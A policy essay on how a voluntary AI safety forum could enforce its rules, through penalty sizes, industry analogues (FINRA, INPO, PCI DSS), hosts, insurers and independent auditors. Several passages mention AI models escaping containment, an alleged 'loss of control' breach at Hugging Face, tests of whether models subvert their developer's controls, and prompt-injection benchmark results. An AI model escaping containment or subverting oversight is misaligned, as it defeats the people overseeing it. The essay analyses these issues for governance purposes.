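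The programme may have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that plants whose owners took part had fewer accidents. A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the owner's plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If the same holds for AI, voluntary rules will work better for containing models under test than for preventing the release of dangerous ones. Researchers could not yet repeat either study for AI, because no law requires developers to report escapes and near misses in a comparable form.

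### How large a penalty has to be

Let G be what a company gains from a breach, p the chance that someone detects it, and F the penalty. A breach leaves the company worse off on average if p × F is larger than G, so F has to exceed G ÷ p.

Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. That is $1.25 billion a week. Suppose a company of this size skips a required test and launches a model one week early, which adds 5%, or $62.5 million, to that week's revenue. If the forum detects 25% of such breaches, the penalty has to exceed $250 million for breaches to lose money on average. The 5% and the 25% are assumptions, and nobody has measured either.

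The table keeps the 5% and varies the other two numbers.

| Launch comes early by | Gain | Penalty needed at 10% detection | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $62.5 million | $625 million | $250 million | $125 million |
| 4 weeks | $250 million | $2.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 12 weeks | $750 million | $7.5 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |

Revenue overstates the gain, since the company has to pay for the computers that serve its extra customers, but some of the customers it wins that week may stay for years. A fixed sum would ruin a start-up, so the forum could instead set the penalty as a share of revenue. For the one-week case at 25% detection, the penalty would be about 0.4% of a year's sales, whatever the size of the company.

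No existing AI body could collect anything like this. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, runs on about $3 million a year. If expulsion is a forum's only sanction, membership has to be worth more than $250 million to the company facing expulsion.

Some laws aren't much stronger. California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so a developer that gained $62.5 million from a single violation would still profit even if it were certain to be caught. The European Union's AI Act is a stronger deterrent because it allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year, which would be $1.95 billion for a company with $65 billion in turnover. But the EU can impose that fine only for breaking the Act, and it need not impose the maximum.

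The forum can deter breaches with smaller penalties if it detects more of them. Outsiders can do some of the detection once a model is on the market. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the start-up Gray Swan now runs 17 benchmarks on released models and pays for its public evaluations itself. In its prompt-injection test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed the attackers' hidden instructions 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did so 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan has commercial ties to Nvidia, since the two have developed new benchmarks together, but it still published the poor result for Nvidia's model. Tests like these can't show what a model did inside its developer's laboratory, so the forum needs inspectors with access to the laboratory to check containment.

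The calculation also assumes that the company chose to break the rule, but OpenAI did not choose to break into Hugging Face. If the forum fined companies $250 million for every escape, their staff would have good reason not to look for escapes, and p would fall. The forum should reserve large penalties for concealing an incident or skipping a required check. A company that reports an accident promptly should pay the forum little or nothing, though it may still owe its victims compensation.

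### Brokers, reactors and card payments

SAFA's founders want to imitate FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms and can demand documents and testimony. It can also fine, suspend or expel them. Its legal basis is the Maloney Act of 1938, which let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline their members. In 1983 Congress made membership practically compulsory for firms that deal with the public, so an expelled firm generally has to stop doing so.

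The SEC supervises FINRA in turn. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. This supervision is legally necessary and also guards against abuse. In 2024, after the brokerage firm Alpine Securities sued, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member under a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was concerned that a private body would be using government power unsupervised.

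SAFA would have no statute requiring developers to join and no agency supervising it. If it expelled Google for skipping a test, Google could keep selling Gemini. Congress could make membership compulsory, but it would also have to give an agency the supervisory role the SEC has. CAISI tests models but has no power to regulate.

The nuclear industry relies less on formal punishment. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant and rates it from 1 to 5. The public never sees the ratings, but the chief executives learn one another's results at a private annual meeting.

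INPO also has financial leverage. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own jointly, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require plant owners to carry insurance. A separate law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes the owners of all reactors contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability cover. Each could owe more than $150 million per reactor, so every utility has a direct interest in how carefully the others operate.

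Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO warned Philadelphia Electric for years about its Peach Bottom plant without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's president resigned. INPO's warnings had much more effect once the regulator had shown it would close a reactor.

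An incident involving one AI developer can affect its rivals, as it could among the utilities. The breach at Hugging Face, for example, brought federal investigators to OpenAI's competitors as well. But the utilities mostly sold power in separate regions, so an engineer from one could inspect another without learning anything that would help win its customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, so a forum that copies INPO's frank ratings and private meetings should hire inspectors who don't work for a rival.

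Card companies enforce security without a regulator. In 2006 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded a council to maintain a common standard, PCI DSS, for protecting customers' card details. The council also approves assessors, but it doesn't punish anyone. Each card company puts the standard into its contracts with banks, and the banks put it into their contracts with shops. If thieves steal card details from a shop that broke the rules, the card company can charge the bank, which passes the cost on to the shop. In the worst case the bank stops processing the shop's card payments, which hardly any large shop could survive.

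The system is better at getting companies assessed than at keeping them secure. Assessors had passed Heartland Payment Systems before the company discovered that thieves had taken the details of more than 100 million cards. Verizon's *2020 Payment Security Report* found that only 27.9% of the organisations it examined were still fully compliant at an interim check in 2019. An assessment shows how a company operates on the days the assessor is there. The company also chooses and pays the assessor.

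| System | Who checks | Who sees the result | Outside power | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Its own examiners | The SEC; the public sees disciplinary records | A law that makes membership compulsory, and the SEC | None without an act of Congress |
| INPO | Its staff and engineers from other utilities | Plant owners, other chief executives and the insurer | Compulsory insurance and a regulator that can close plants | Insurers, if a law required cover |
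| PCI DSS | Approved assessors whom the company hires, or the company itself if it is small | Banks and card companies | Shops' need to accept cards | Cloud hosts, government buyers and model-hosting sites |

### Who could make AI developers pay

Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to the banks in the card system. Amazon, for example, could require in its hosting contracts that developers hold an up-to-date audit of their containment measures, and could suspend any developer that concealed an escape. This would cover Anthropic and many smaller companies, but would hardly affect Google, Meta or xAI, which run their own data centres. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, and Google rents computing power to Anthropic while competing with it, so either might be too lenient or too harsh with Anthropic.

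Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the Accord, but a convener could still ask both to take part as hosts. Under competition law it would be safer for each to set its own contract terms.

Insurers would need the law to require liability cover, because neither the Accord nor SB 53 makes a developer buy insurance, and Google and Meta are rich enough to pay most claims themselves. If a state or Congress required it, insurers would want to know which developers were careful, and could offer lower premiums to those with good audits. They have few past losses on which to base premiums, but nuclear insurers had the same problem and used INPO's inspections. The forum's members could also form a joint insurer in which each paid part of any large claim against another. Meta and Anthropic, for example, would then each have a financial reason to ask how the other contains its agents.

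Government buyers could act sooner, by buying only from AI developers that had passed an audit against the forum's rules on containment and incident reporting. Federal agencies already use a similar programme for cloud services, called FedRAMP, under which accredited assessors check a service's security before agencies rely on it. By the earlier calculation, an audit requirement deters a company only if the contracts it might lose are worth more than $250 million to it. That might well be true of OpenAI, but Meta makes most of its money from advertising and would lose comparatively little. An agency that depends on a model may also be unwilling to give it up.

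Hugging Face is the obvious gatekeeper for open-weight models. The site has more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models, according to Nvidia figures reported in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. Hugging Face could refuse to host a highly capable model unless its developer had published a worst-case test and signed the files. It has intervened before, disabling downloads in 2022 of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board.

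If Hugging Face refused to host a model, it would be harder to find, but its developer could still publish the weights elsewhere, which would be easy for Meta or Alibaba. The sanction is therefore most useful before release, and against smaller developers that rely on the site to reach users.

Hugging Face may also lose its independence. Nvidia agreed in September to buy it for $12.93 billion. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report, says Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. If the deal goes through, Nvidia will own the site that polices other open-weight developers and will also publish its own models there. Its chip business would give it little reason to reject popular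 models. Before relying on Hugging Face, a forum should ask for written hosting rules that also apply to Nvidia's models, and for an outside panel to hear appeals.

None of these parties has the power over AI developers that browser makers have over certificate issuers. Laws against false statements could fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, although a first case often ends in a settlement without a fine. Breaking that settlement can be expensive. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of an earlier privacy order.

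Publicly traded companies also risk lawsuits from investors and the SEC if they mislead the market. Boursorama's *Des responsables de l'administration américaine ont rencontré jeudi les signataires de l'accord*, a translated Reuters report, gives stock tickers for five of the Accord's six signatories, all except OpenAI. A vague claim like "we develop AI responsibly" is hard to disprove, so a forum could ask a senior executive at each member to sign a specific public statement every year, for example that the company reported every known break-in within 72 hours.

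### The Accord's auditors and board committees

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements show how OpenAI interprets the Accord's commitment to hire an external auditor. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents the organisations' work as supporting its commitments under the Accord.

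OpenAI chose the four itself. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them good choices, and the Accord lets every company choose its own. The danger is that an auditor who criticises a client may not be hired again. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring and paying their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

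A forum could likewise have members pay into a common fund and have its staff assign auditors by lot from a qualified list. SAFA plans to accredit auditors, which would keep out incompetent ones, but the payment-card system shows that accreditation doesn't remove the pressure to please a client. The main obstacle is that few organisations can do this work, and assigning auditors by lot achieves little if only two are available and one already works for the company.

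The four assessors have substantial but uneven access to OpenAI. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, among other things, according to ITPro. Apollo will examine four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert its controls during internal use. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models as they train.

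The four tasks leave much of the Accord uncovered. Business Standard reports that the Accord's first layer includes monitoring for biological and chemical threats, but none of the tasks deals mainly with those, and none deals with the theft of weights. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may add tasks on these later.

Access to people is narrower still, despite Altman's September promise of employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with bad news about the company might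 well keep quiet under that rule. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Auditors who can read monitoring logs may find warnings like those that preceded the Hugging Face breach, but they will often need staff messages to learn why nobody acted on them. A forum's audit standard should give auditors access to both, and the right to speak to any employee in private.

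Apollo has negotiated fairly good terms on publication. According to thezvi, it will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

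Other evaluators may get less. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that both companies sought control over what auditors published, in negotiations that lasted into October. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves its new evaluators' reports, and OpenAI defended cuts to reports as a way to protect confidential information. Some secrecy is reasonable. INPO also keeps its ratings from the public, but it shows them to an insurer and to other chief executives, whereas under the Accord the auditor's report goes only to the company's own board committee.

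The forum could require two versions of each audit report. The auditor would publish a short version with its conclusion, the scope of its work and anything the company had refused to show it. Outsiders could then see whether Meta's auditor had examined as much as Anthropic's. The auditor would send the full version to the forum's staff, who would keep trade secrets from the other members.

Apollo's final conclusions may also come too late for OpenAI's board committee, which aims to meet by 31 January 2027. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. If they started when OpenAI signed, they will finish in mid-March, about six weeks after that date. The committee would then have to review compliance without Apollo's final conclusions, though it could ask for an interim report.

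A board committee's strength also depends on its power over the chief executive. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to overrule its internal safety group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholders' votes and can replace the directors. The Accord doesn't say that the committee can stop a launch. A forum could ask each member to publish a resolution giving its committee that power, and to announce within days if management overrules the committee or the board removes anyone from it.

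If a company fails its audit, the Accord only requires the committee to get the problem fixed. Outside authorities can still act, as California did when it sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its assessors. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The suit responds to harm that the state says has already happened, so it doesn't give any company a reason to fear a bad audit before something goes wrong.

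Members could create that reason by contract. Each could deposit money with an independent trustee and lose it if an outside panel found that it had hidden an incident or obstructed its auditor. American courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties that are out of proportion to the harm, and the retailer Genesco sued Visa on such grounds in 2013 to recover more than $13 million. A deposit that covered the cost of investigating an incident and warning the victims would be easier to defend, but would probably fall far short of $250 million. To make up the difference, the forum would have to rely on customers refusing to buy from companies that fail their audits, or on a law that lets a public agency impose the fine.
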